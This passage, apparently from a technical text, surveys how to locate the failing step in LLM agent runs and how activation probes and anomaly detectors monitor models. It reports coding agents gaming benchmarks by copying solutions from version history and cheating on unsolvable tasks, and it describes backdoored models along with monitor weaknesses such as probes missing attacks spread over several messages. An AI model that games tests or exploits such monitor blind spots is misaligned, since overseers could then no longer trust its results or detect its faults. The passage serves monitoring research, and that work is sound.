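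Privacy rules can stop an investigation even after it has found the right slice. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. A program can count errors without anyone reading the text, but an engineer usually needs an example to reproduce a fault. In both of its investigations, Anthropic relied partly on users who sent in specific cases. These reports help engineers reproduce a fault, but they are unreliable for estimating how common it is, because the people who send them are not a random sample of those affected.

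## Finding the input or step responsible for a failure

The airline's engineers have narrowed Tuesday's extra complaints down to baggage questions, so they can now read individual conversations that ended in a complaint. Each conversation is a run, a sequence of steps carried out by the router, the search, the model and the tool. At first the engineers know only that the run failed. They want to find the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

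### Why the outcome does not identify the step

A failed run is like a group test that includes every step, so the result doesn't rule out any of them. In the following run, a customer asks to add a second bag. The fee for a second bag has been $55 since Monday.

| Step | What happened | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The router labels the message as a baggage question | None |
| 2 | The model looks up the booking under a mistyped reference and finds nothing | A mistake that step 3 repairs |
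| 3 | The model tries again with the right reference | Repair |
| 4 | The search returns last year's fee table, which lists $40 | Decisive step |
| 5 | The model quotes $40 | Inherited error |
| 6 | The tool charges $40, and the booking system reports $15 outstanding | Inherited error |
| 7 | The model asks for another $15, and the customer complains | Visible error |

The customer complains about step 7, although asking for the $15 was correct by then. An engineer who looked for the first mistake would blame step 2, which had no effect on the outcome. Correcting step 4 would have prevented the complaint. Correcting step 5 might also have prevented it, if the model had responded to the date on the table by searching again, but step 4 came first.

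Ordinary programs often stop with an error message at the point of failure. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that systems built on LLMs can fail silently and that their runs can be long. Such a system often takes more than 40 steps to fix a software bug.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether LLMs can find the decisive step by reading a log. Their benchmark, Who&When, covers systems in which several agents cooperate, each of them an LLM with its own role and tools. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run after someone corrects step *t*. The decisive step of a failed run is

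*t** = the smallest *t* for which *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems that were trying to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic research tasks. For 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled a team of GPT-4o agents to suit the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

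Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each run, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, explained their choice, and noted whether they had doubts. They then discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, and checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using an LLM as the investigator:

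- All at once: the LLM reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: it reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step remains.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o, averaged over the two kinds of system and over tests with and without the right answer to the original question.

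| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading everything at once helped the model identify the agent, but it picked the right step less often than random guessing would. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of retrieving a detail from a long text. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and 15 sound steps precede the decisive one, the step-by-step method reaches the decisive step only 46% of the time. Binary search resembles the airline's halving of its policy pages, except that the LLM only reads each half instead of testing it. A run of 64 steps requires six judgements, and if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right in only 26% of runs.

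Combining methods raised step accuracy on the hand-crafted system from 7.9% to 12.3%. The LLM first read the whole log to choose an agent, then examined only that agent's steps. This used 70% more text than the step-by-step method. Although most of the individual attributions were wrong, all three methods agreed with the experts about which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often, so a developer could have learned which agent to improve first.

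### Results in 2026

Later methods locate many more of the decisive steps. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) use an LLM to work out how the steps depend on each other. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, which scores each step.

| Method | Runs from Who&When | Model | Right step |
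|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | All 184 | GLM-5.2 | 52.7% |
| FALAT | 126 from algorithm-generated systems | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% |
| FALAT | 58 from the hand-crafted system | DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.1% |
| SOAP | Half of the 126, held out for testing | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% |
| SOAP | Half of the 58, held out for testing | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the models and test runs differ. SOAP's last result comes from tests on 29 runs at a time, so the standard error of a single test is about 9 percentage points, which is larger than SOAP's lead over FALAT.

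Newer models account for part of the progress. With GPT-4o in 2025, binary search found about 16% of the decisive steps when every run was weighted equally. When Deng and colleagues repeated it with Qwen3.8-Max, it found 37.5%. Long runs remain difficult even for the best method, DeFA, which found the decisive step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130.

### Separating introduced errors from inherited ones

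FALAT first describes how the task should go, using the question, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. It does not use the intermediate steps yet, because a run can look consistent after an early error. It then summarises the log at several levels of detail and collects suspicious steps, such as one where an agent ignores a tool's error message.

Next, an LLM labels the links between these steps. The labels determine which suspects remain:

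| Link between an earlier and a later step | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The later step builds on the earlier one | If the earlier step was wrong, blame moves back to it |
| The later step introduces a new error | The later step remains a suspect |
| The later step corrects the earlier one | The earlier step is no longer a suspect if its effects end there |
| The later step repeats the earlier one or ignores it | No blame passes between them |
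| Nothing later uses the earlier step's output | The earlier step is no longer a suspect |

In the airline's run, step 3 corrects step 2, so FALAT removes step 2 from the list of suspects. Steps 5 to 7 build on step 4, the search, so FALAT traces their errors back to it. FALAT then ranks the remaining suspects and checks whether each of the top three introduced its own error and whether correcting it would have been enough to prevent the failure. It chooses the earliest step that passes both checks, then compares it with the neighbouring steps in case one of them explains the failure better.

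The link labels improve accuracy less than the summaries do. With GPT-5.4-Mini on the algorithm-generated systems, removing the labels reduced accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3%, while removing the summaries reduced it to 31.7%. Rafi and colleagues warn that FALAT, which processes the log in separate windows, may miss dependencies between distant steps.

DeFA builds two graphs. The first records how steps use earlier material, for example by acting on an instruction or calculating with a retrieved number. The second starts from suspicious steps and traces the sources and effects of their errors. In one run from Who&When, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, another compared it with a second ranking at step 16, and step 19 reported five films in common when the right answer was six. The table from step 12 included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the agent at step 16 had overlooked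 it. DeFA therefore attributed the failure to step 16, as the experts had.

Deng and colleagues tested the contribution of the second graph by removing its links just before the final decision. The LLM still received the same suspects and evidence, but accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The list of suspects also limits accuracy to 83.2%, the share of runs in which it included the experts' choice.

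### Learning to score steps from whole-run labels

It is usually much cheaper to find out whether a run failed than to label its steps. Multiple-instance learning is a way to train a local monitor from such labels. Each run is a group with a single label, and the training adjusts a score for every step until the scores together predict the label. In one simple version, *pₜ* is the probability that step *t* causes a failure by itself, and the whole run fails with probability

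1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

If step 4 of the airline's run has a probability of 0.9 and the other six steps have 0.01 each, the run fails with a probability of about 0.91. Training can find such scores because the same kinds of step also occur in other runs. Router decisions like step 1 appear in thousands of successful conversations, so their scores have to be low.

The approach can't tell which of two kinds of step is responsible for a failure if they always occur together. Suppose the model quotes $40 every time the search returns the old table, and never otherwise. Giving 0.9 to step 5 and 0.01 to step 4 then predicts every outcome as well as the reverse, and more such runs would not help. The engineers would need runs in which only one of the steps occurs, such as conversations where the model ignored the old table and searched again. Successful runs can also mislead the training,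 because they may contain bad steps that the system later repaired.

SOAP uses similar data, but all of its runs failed. Each run contains at least one bad step, but nobody has marked which. SOAP represents each step as a list of numbers from the activations of an open-weight model. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the main patterns in these numbers describe ordinary behaviour. A step that matches a selected band of patterns poorly gets a high error score.

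This score alone tends to favour late steps, which often look worse than the mistake that led to them. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. To correct for it, SOAP adds to each step's score *Sᵢ* a share of the scores of later steps that depend on it:

new score = *Sᵢ* + *γBᵢ*,

where *Bᵢ* is a weighted average of those later scores and *γ* sets the strength of the correction. The weights come from the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. In the settings that worked best on the algorithm-generated systems, *γ* is 0.6 and each step is linked only to the earlier step it depends on most.

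Suppose steps 4 to 7 of the airline's run have scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, so that step 7 looks worst. If steps 5 and 7 depend mainly on step 4, the new score of step 4 is

0.5 + 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.86.

Step 7 has no later steps and stays at 0.8, so SOAP now selects step 4. The correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the algorithm-generated systems, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the longer hand-crafted runs.

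SOAP needs a small number of labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose its settings, including the band of patterns, using step labels from a fifth of the runs, which is about 25 runs for the algorithm-generated systems and 12 for the hand-crafted one. The choice of band can greatly affect accuracy. On the algorithm-generated systems, using all 20 leading patterns instead of the selected band gave an accuracy of only 12.2% before the correction.

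It is also unclear how much SOAP learns from the failures themselves. When the researchers replaced the failed runs with a mix of successful and failed new GPT-4o runs, accuracy was 46.6%, almost the same as before. SOAP may mainly learn what ordinary steps look like. If so, it would miss a fault present in nearly every run.

### Progress advantage

Step scores can also come from the training that many LLMs have already had. In reinforcement learning, a model often receives a reward only for the outcome of a whole run, but the training changes the probability of every action in the run. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) recovers a score for each action by comparing the trained model with an earlier version, the reference model.

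The training seeks a high reward, with a penalty of strength *β* for departing from the reference model. The best possible model under this rule gives action *a* in situation *s* the probability

π*(*a*|*s*) = π_ref(*a*|*s*) × exp((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)) / *β*),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, *Q* is the expected future return after action *a*, and *V* is the value of the situation before the model chooses. Rearranging gives

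*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*) = *β* ln(π*(*a*|*s*) / π_ref(*a*|*s*)).

The left side is the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the model could expect in that situation. Oh and colleagues call it the progress advantage. If training raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the token's advantage is *β* ln 3, or 1.1*β*. If training lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.05, the advantage is −1.4*β*. To find the decisive error, Oh and colleagues combine the token advantages within each step and pick the step with the lowest result.

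In principle, this score separates introduced errors from inherited ones, because the situation *s* includes everything that has already happened. Quoting $40 is a reasonable action for a model that has just read a table listing $40. But the score applies only to a model's actions. If the airline's search is a separate program, the method cannot score step 4 and would have to select a different step.

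The formula also assumes that training reached the best possible model, which outsiders can hardly check. Companies often do not release the true reference model, so users have to substitute a public one. Oh and colleagues measured the effect of this substitution in the puzzle game Sokoban, using the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the true reference model, they picked a successful attempt every time. With a substitute, they did only 4.1 percentage points better than a random choice.

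The token scores also have to be pooled, and the best pooling method varied with the task and the model. On the hand-crafted runs in Who&When, the progress advantage came close to AgenTracer, a model trained to find decisive steps. Rafi and colleagues list AgenTracer's accuracy on those runs as 20.7%, so a score like this is better for suggesting which steps to inspect than for establishing which step caused the failure.

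### Comparing groups of runs

All these methods start from a run already known to have failed, but some faults produce runs that appear to succeed. For example, a coding agent being tested may copy the solution from the project's version history, where the test's designers left it by mistake. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, which judged it routine. The model recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

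Hodoscope, their tool, looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, and leaves it to a person to decide whether they are a problem. An LLM first summarises each action in general terms, so that two agents searching different projects for a function get nearly the same description. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For group *g*, it calculates at each point of the map

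Δ_g = density of group *g* − average density of the other groups.

A high value means the behaviour is typical of that group alone. The tool can also suggest an order for reviewing the actions, which favours high values but spreads the choices across the map so that the reviewer does not keep reading similar actions.

Zhong and colleagues measured reviewer effort as the number of actions a person would read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

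| Test | Hodoscope | Group comparison switched off | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0: copying code from version history | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench: cheating on unsolvable tasks | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench: looking up fixes in version history | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reading in random order. The comparison between groups was essential only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, reading the most common kinds of action first worked almost as well.

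The measure favours the tool in two ways. A fixed rule identified the misbehaviour, whereas a person might read a suspicious action without recognising it. The count also covers only the group that contained the problem, and a reviewer who did not know which group that was would have to search the others too. But the Commit0 problem was a new discovery. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the version history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

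The airline could use the same approach to compare Tuesday's baggage conversations with the previous week's. The tool needs such a comparison group, and it loses its advantage if the misbehaviour is equally common in every group. A problem that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster. Many of the differences the tool finds will be harmless, such as one model tending to debug differently.

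### How reliable the step labels are

An accuracy of 52.7% on Who&When is the rate of agreement with the experts' labels, some of which may be wrong. The experts doubted 15% to 30% of their first choices. Only one expert labelled each run in the first round, and Zhang and colleagues report disagreement rates only for the doubtful cases. The final labels are a consensus, so they do not show how often three people working independently would have chosen the same step. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, a perfect method would score about 90%, and a lead of a few points could come more from matching the experts' habits than from locating errors correctly.

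The definition also leaves room for disagreement. In its formal version, correcting a step means correcting all later steps too. Taken literally, this would make the mistyped reference in step 2 of the airline's run decisive, because a run that is correct from step 2 onwards succeeds. FALAT and DeFA instead base the decision on what would happen if the run continued from the corrected step without further corrections, which rules out step 2.

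The difficulty with their version is instead that a run may have no single decisive step. If the search had returned the old fee and the tool had also charged the wrong card, correcting either error alone would not have saved the run. FALAT's definition covers this case by using the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough, although Who&When has only one label per run to compare that set with.

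When several steps qualify, the rules for choosing among them also differ. The benchmark's definition selects the earliest, but Zhang and colleagues describe their experts as picking the most severe mistakes. DeFA chooses the step that most directly explains the failure. A method can therefore lose marks for naming a step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

The experts chose the labels by judging what would have happened if a step had been corrected, without rerunning the system to check. In FALAT and DeFA, an LLM makes the same judgement. Testing a correction by rerunning the system is difficult because results vary by chance, as Huo and colleagues note. If a system succeeds in 30% of reruns from a certain step even without a correction, one success after the correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. If 14 of 20 reruns succeeded with the correction and 6 of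 20 without it, the evidence would be stronger, because the difference would be 2.5 standard errors. Some steps, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can't safely be repeated, as Oh and colleagues point out.

Planting the errors avoids some of this uncertainty, because the researchers know where they put them. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to the benchmark, uses planted errors and accepts more than one answer for some runs. On 300 of its text-based runs, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time, and even the all-at-once method reached 69.7% with the same model. Better labels may explain part of the improvement, but planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

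To test whether the diagnoses were useful, Deng and colleagues also gave DeFA's analyses of failed runs to a system that writes instructions for agents working with spreadsheets. On 100 new tasks, the agents' accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analyses, depending on the model and the initial instructions. This supports the diagnoses as a whole, but a diagnosis's explanation of what went wrong could help an agent even if the diagnosis named the wrong step.

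## What monitors of internal states can locate

Logs show what a model read and wrote at the step that failed, but not what happened inside the network. An engineer with a running copy of the model can also read its activations. She might use a probe, a small classifier that checks for a kind of problem someone has already labelled, or an anomaly detector, which checks for any departure from normal activity. Both can score individual tokens, so they seem able to locate a problem very precisely, but researchers usually test only whether the combined score for a whole message detects the problem, which is less demanding.

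### From token scores to one score

While an LLM processes a text, it represents every token at every layer as a list of numbers, often several thousand. If *x*ⱼ is the list for token *j* at one layer, a linear probe gives that token the score

*z*ⱼ = *w* · *x*ⱼ + *b*.

The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant. Training chooses the weights so that high scores go with the problem. People normally label whole messages, so the probe also needs a rule for pooling the *n* token scores:

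- Mean: (*z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ) / *n*.
- Maximum: the largest *z*ⱼ.
- Rolling window: the largest value of (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₊₁ + … + *z*ₜ₊ₘ₋₁) / *m*, the mean of *m* neighbouring scores.
- Attention: Σ *a*ⱼ*z*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ), and *s*ⱼ is a second learned score for how much token *j* should count.

Suppose the airline trains a probe to detect wrong fees, and the eight tokens of a short reply have scores *z* of −2, −2, −2, 1, 5, 3, −2 and −1. The attention score *s* is 3 for the fifth token and 0 for the others. The same eight tokens might occur in a conversation of 10,000 tokens, where the other tokens all have *z* = −2 and *s* = 0.

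| Pooling rule | Short reply | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Rolling window of three tokens | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Attention | 3.5 | −2.0 |

Attention pooling gives the fifth token 74% of the weight in the short reply but only 0.2% in the long conversation, because the weights must sum to 1. Taking the maximum or using a rolling window preserves the signal, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm.

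### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind met both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They built probes for Gemini, the company's LLM, to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. To create the long attacks, the researchers inserted a harmful request at the beginning of such a collection of code, at the end, or just before the last part.

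| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average of token scores, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum of each of several learned scores, added together | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within windows of 10 tokens, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

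In these results, the attention probes raised no false alarms and missed seven out of eight attacks, although the paper's text describes them as over-triggering on long inputs. The probes that over-triggered were those that used a maximum. A version that added the maxima of 20 learned scores raised false alarms on 82.1% of the long ordinary prompts.

When trained on long prompts, the attention probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks, with 1.2% false alarms, but this training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed design for further tests because it performed significantly better than the simpler designs. Its overall error was also close to that of the attention probe trained on long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. The windowed probe still missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several messages and flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about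 computer security.

A ten-token window in a 900,000-token prompt would be a very precise location, and the researchers knew where they had inserted each harmful request. But the error rates measure only whether a probe flagged the prompt, not whether its highest-scoring window fell inside the request.

The study also combined the windowed probe with an LLM in a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the LLM. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the LLM because Gemini has already computed the activations. When Kramár and colleagues sent the most uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for the probe or the LLM alone. They used a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. One cascade had a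 lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap for most of these comparisons, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

A cascade corrects the probe's mistakes only when the probe's confidence is low. In the airline's example, mean pooling gives the long conversation a score of −2.0, the same as a conversation without a wrong fee, so the system would accept the long conversation without sending it to the LLM.

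### Maximum pooling for long answers

The maximum works better if it has useful features to choose from. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, built a probe that detects factual errors in an LLM's answers. It first converts each token's activation into 256 learned features, with negative values set to zero. It then keeps the highest value of each feature anywhere in the answer and calculates a weighted sum:

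score = Σ_f *w*_f × (largest value of feature *f* over all tokens).

Fujikawa and Sato tested three LLMs on prompts that ask for long factual answers, which were limited to 1,024 tokens. Another LLM judged from its own knowledge whether each answer was correct. The table shows the AUROC for their method, for mean pooling of the same kind of features, and for the better of two probes that read a fixed position in the answer.

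| Model | Fixed position | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.748 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

For Mistral Nemo, the maximum outperformed the mean by 8.1 points with a limit of 256 tokens and by 12.1 points with the longer limit. This fits the theory that averaging dilutes a local error, but the longer answers also came from different prompts, and few of them contained errors. The training data for the longer limit included only 69 incorrect answers from Mistral Nemo and 35 from Llama 3.3 70B.

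The order of the calculation also mattered. On short questions, extracting features first and then taking the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Taking the maximum of the raw activations and then extracting features did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve.

The same design makes the result harder to locate. With 256 features, the maximum may combine values from dozens of tokens, so no single token need be responsible for a high score. Fujikawa and Sato leave locating errors within an answer to future work.

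### Problems and keywords

A high token score may only mean that a sensitive word has appeared. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that look for requests related to biological and chemical weapons. Biologists and chemists use many of the same terms in legitimate work, and a probe that relies on its highest scores can raise an alarm after a few such words.

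Their method requires evidence from more of the text. It averages the scores of every 16 consecutive tokens and then, during training, takes the mean of the *K* highest averages:

score = (1/*K*) × (sum of the *K* highest window averages).

They used *K* = 8. For harmless conversations, they also added a penalty for uneven scores, which teaches the probe not to respond to isolated words. The penalty is needed because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One token that scores 40 among zeros raises the averages of 16 windows to 2.5, so the eight highest averages could all come from that token.

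He and colleagues measured performance at low false-alarm rates, between 0.1% and 10%, on a scale where a perfect probe scores 100% and random guessing about 2%. On an in-house set of biology conversations, their probe for Llama 3.1 scored 68.3% and the windowed design from the Gemini study scored 19.6%. On another biology test, the scores were much closer, at 96.0% and 93.4% respectively.

The chemistry results show that the subject of a conversation still affects the score. The researchers compared one set of harmful requests with several kinds of harmless text.

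| Harmless text | Score of the new method with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Science questions from school and college exams | 99.9% |
| Chatbot users' questions on other subjects | 87.6% |
| Chatbot users' questions about chemistry | 68.0% |

The probe responds to more than harmful intent, since harmless questions about chemistry are harder to distinguish from harmful ones than questions about cooking are. He et al. acknowledge that their method still performs worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

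Labels for whole conversations cannot distinguish a harmful request from a keyword that always accompanies it, just as records of failed runs cannot distinguish between steps that always occur together. An engineer can check which of the two the probe has learned by replacing the keyword with a neutral word in a harmful request, and by adding the keyword to a harmless message. If the score falls in the first test and rises in the second, the probe is detecting the keyword rather than the harmful request.

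Even a probe that responds to the right problem may score it in the wrong place, because the activation at each token reflects everything the model has read up to that point. When the airline's assistant quotes $40 for a second bag, a probe could give the "$40" a high score because the fee conflicts with something earlier in the conversation. The conflict would become visible at that token, but the decisive step was the search that returned the old table.

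### Measuring distance from normal activations

Probes need labelled examples of the problem. Anomaly detectors need only trusted inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally. The simplest kind fits a normal distribution to the activations for these inputs, with mean *μ* and covariance matrix *C*, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. A new activation *x* then has the Mahalanobis distance

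*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).

With only one number, the Mahalanobis distance is the size of the z-score. With more, it also reflects how unusual their combination is. Suppose two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that gives 2 and 2 has a distance of 2.1, whereas one that gives 2 and −2 has a distance of 8.9. Each number is equally far from its mean in both cases, but in the second, two numbers that normally rise together have moved in opposite directions.

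This monitor is local, but the distance it computes is still an aggregate over thousands of numbers. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 numbers, *D*² has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. If a fault moves one number by four standard deviations and that number is independent of the rest, *D*² rises by 16, less than a fifth of its own standard deviation. A change that is obvious in one unit would therefore not be noticeable in the total.

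### Where anomaly detection failed on "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested mechanistic anomaly detectors on models with a known fault. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group (the "Alice" group) and to use an unreliable shortcut when it contained a name from another (the "Bob" group). They gave the detectors easy questions with Alice-group names as examples of normal behaviour, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish the two groups on difficult questions with new names.

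An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name. With 16 names in each group, the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral did worse, or no better, on every task except modular addition. Some of its earlier success probably came from the names.

Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors and layers. The table shows the average AUROC for each task and the best result, which is optimistic because they could identify it only after the test.

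| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection was nearly perfect for arithmetic and close to chance in several other cases. Detectors for Llama also scored low on three tasks where the model had not properly learned the shortcut, so there was little to detect. Llama did behave differently for the two groups of names on the population and sentiment tasks, so the failures there need another explanation. In the population task, the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions and "false" for all the difficult ones. This large change in the normal cases could have hidden the shortcut, but detectors for Mistral still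 detected it.

Using several detectors at once would have added little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.97 with that of a detector based on neighbouring activations, and at 0.99 with that of one based on learned features that had never been active on trusted inputs. The correlation fell to 0.60 for a detector that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer, but a simple combination of the two kinds of detector still did not improve the results.

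The shortcut sometimes gave the right answer, so it was possible to check whether the detectors responded to mistakes. The Mahalanobis detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where both groups should give the same answer and 0.790 where the answers differed. It therefore detected the shortcut about as well when the shortcut led to the right answer. An alarm can help someone understand how the model reached an answer, but it does not show that the answer is wrong.

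### Comparing how answers depend on the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare inputs without measuring distances between activations. They ask whether the model's answer depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted inputs. To find out, they make many small random changes to the weights. After each change, they record the loss, a number that rises as the model finds an answer less probable, for the new input and for every trusted one. The right answer to the new input is unknown, so they use the answer that the original model gave. The score is the average correlation:

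score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ corr(loss on trusted input *i*, loss on the new input).

If the airline's model handles a new baggage question in the usual way, changes that lower its confidence in other baggage answers should also lower its confidence in this one. A low score means no trusted input accounts for the answer well.

The main tests used backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. On language models, the method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested. On image classifiers, its average effectiveness rating on a standard benchmark was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The method requires access to the model's weights and a trusted set that covers the model's normal uses.

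The average correlation also responded to unfamiliar images, which need not indicate a fault. In one image model, the correlations between pairs of inputs separated these images from those with a backdoor trigger. Keenan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that the full pattern of correlations can distinguish anomalies that the average cannot.

### Harmless novelty and familiar faults

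An anomaly score measures how much a new case differs from the trusted inputs, and most unfamiliar cases are harmless. Suppose the airline begins to serve customers in Portuguese, a language missing from its trusted set. On the first day, 200 of its 10,000 conversations are in Portuguese, and all of them exceed the threshold. Another 20 conversations contain a fault in the model, and 10 of these exceed it. If the monitor also falsely flags 1% of the remaining conversations, it raises 308 alarms, of which 10 are due to the fault.

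Adding Portuguese conversations to the trusted set would remove most of the false alarms, but the detector would then treat any fault already present in those conversations as normal.

A monitor can also make the opposite error and miss a fault that looks familiar. When the search returned last year's table on Tuesday, the model read a fee of $40 and quoted it, as it had done correctly thousands of times before the fee changed. Its activations were probably normal, because it was doing its own part properly. An anomaly detector on the model could miss the problem, and if it did raise an alarm, engineers would still have to find out whether the message, the retrieved text or the network had caused it.

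### Searching for unusual inputs and units together

A fault may affect only a few conversations and a few units of the network, so that neither the average conversation nor the average unit looks unusual. Subset scanning searches for the group of inputs and the group of units that are most unusual together. It comes from disease surveillance, where statisticians look for a group of districts with an unexpected number of cases.

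The engineers first record each unit's activations on clean inputs. For every new conversation and unit, they then calculate a p-value, the share of clean inputs on which that unit was at least as active. If they choose some conversations and some units, they have *N* p-values, and in a healthy system a share *α* of these should be below *α*. If the actual share is *a*, and *a* is larger than *α*, one common measure of the excess is the Berk–Jones statistic:

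*N* × [*a* ln(*a*/*α*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *α*))].

Suppose a fault makes 20 of 1,000 units unusually active in five of 100 conversations, and half of the 100 affected p-values fall below 0.01. Across all 100,000 p-values, about 1,049 would be below 0.01 instead of the expected 1,000, an excess of only 1.6 standard deviations if the p-values were independent. For the affected group alone, the Berk–Jones statistic is 161.

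The engineers cannot try every group, since 100 conversations have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. But if they hold the units and *α* fixed, they can rank the conversations by how many of their p-values are below *α*. The best group of any given size consists of the conversations at the top of this ranking, so there are only 100 groups to check. They then hold the chosen conversations fixed and rank the units in the same way, alternating until the statistic stops rising. The search can stop at a group that is better than similar groups but not the best overall, so they repeat it from several random starting points.

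A search this wide always finds something, even in a healthy system. About 10 of the 1,000 units would be below 0.01 in a typical conversation. A group made up of that conversation and those 10 units has a statistic of 46, and the highest-scoring of 100 conversations would reach about 80. The engineers therefore have to run the same search on clean conversations to learn how high the best result goes by chance. Real searches also try several values of *α*, which raises the best chance result further.

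A successful scan identifies both the affected conversations and the units involved, which is more specific than a single distance for each input. But the group it finds may reflect only a difference in language if it consists of the five customers who wrote in Portuguese and the units that respond to Portuguese.

### Kaplan's study of disposition drift

Internal readings can also show that a whole model has changed, for example after an update. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared such readings with changes in behaviour. The paper defines a disposition as a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests, and drift as a change in such a tendency.

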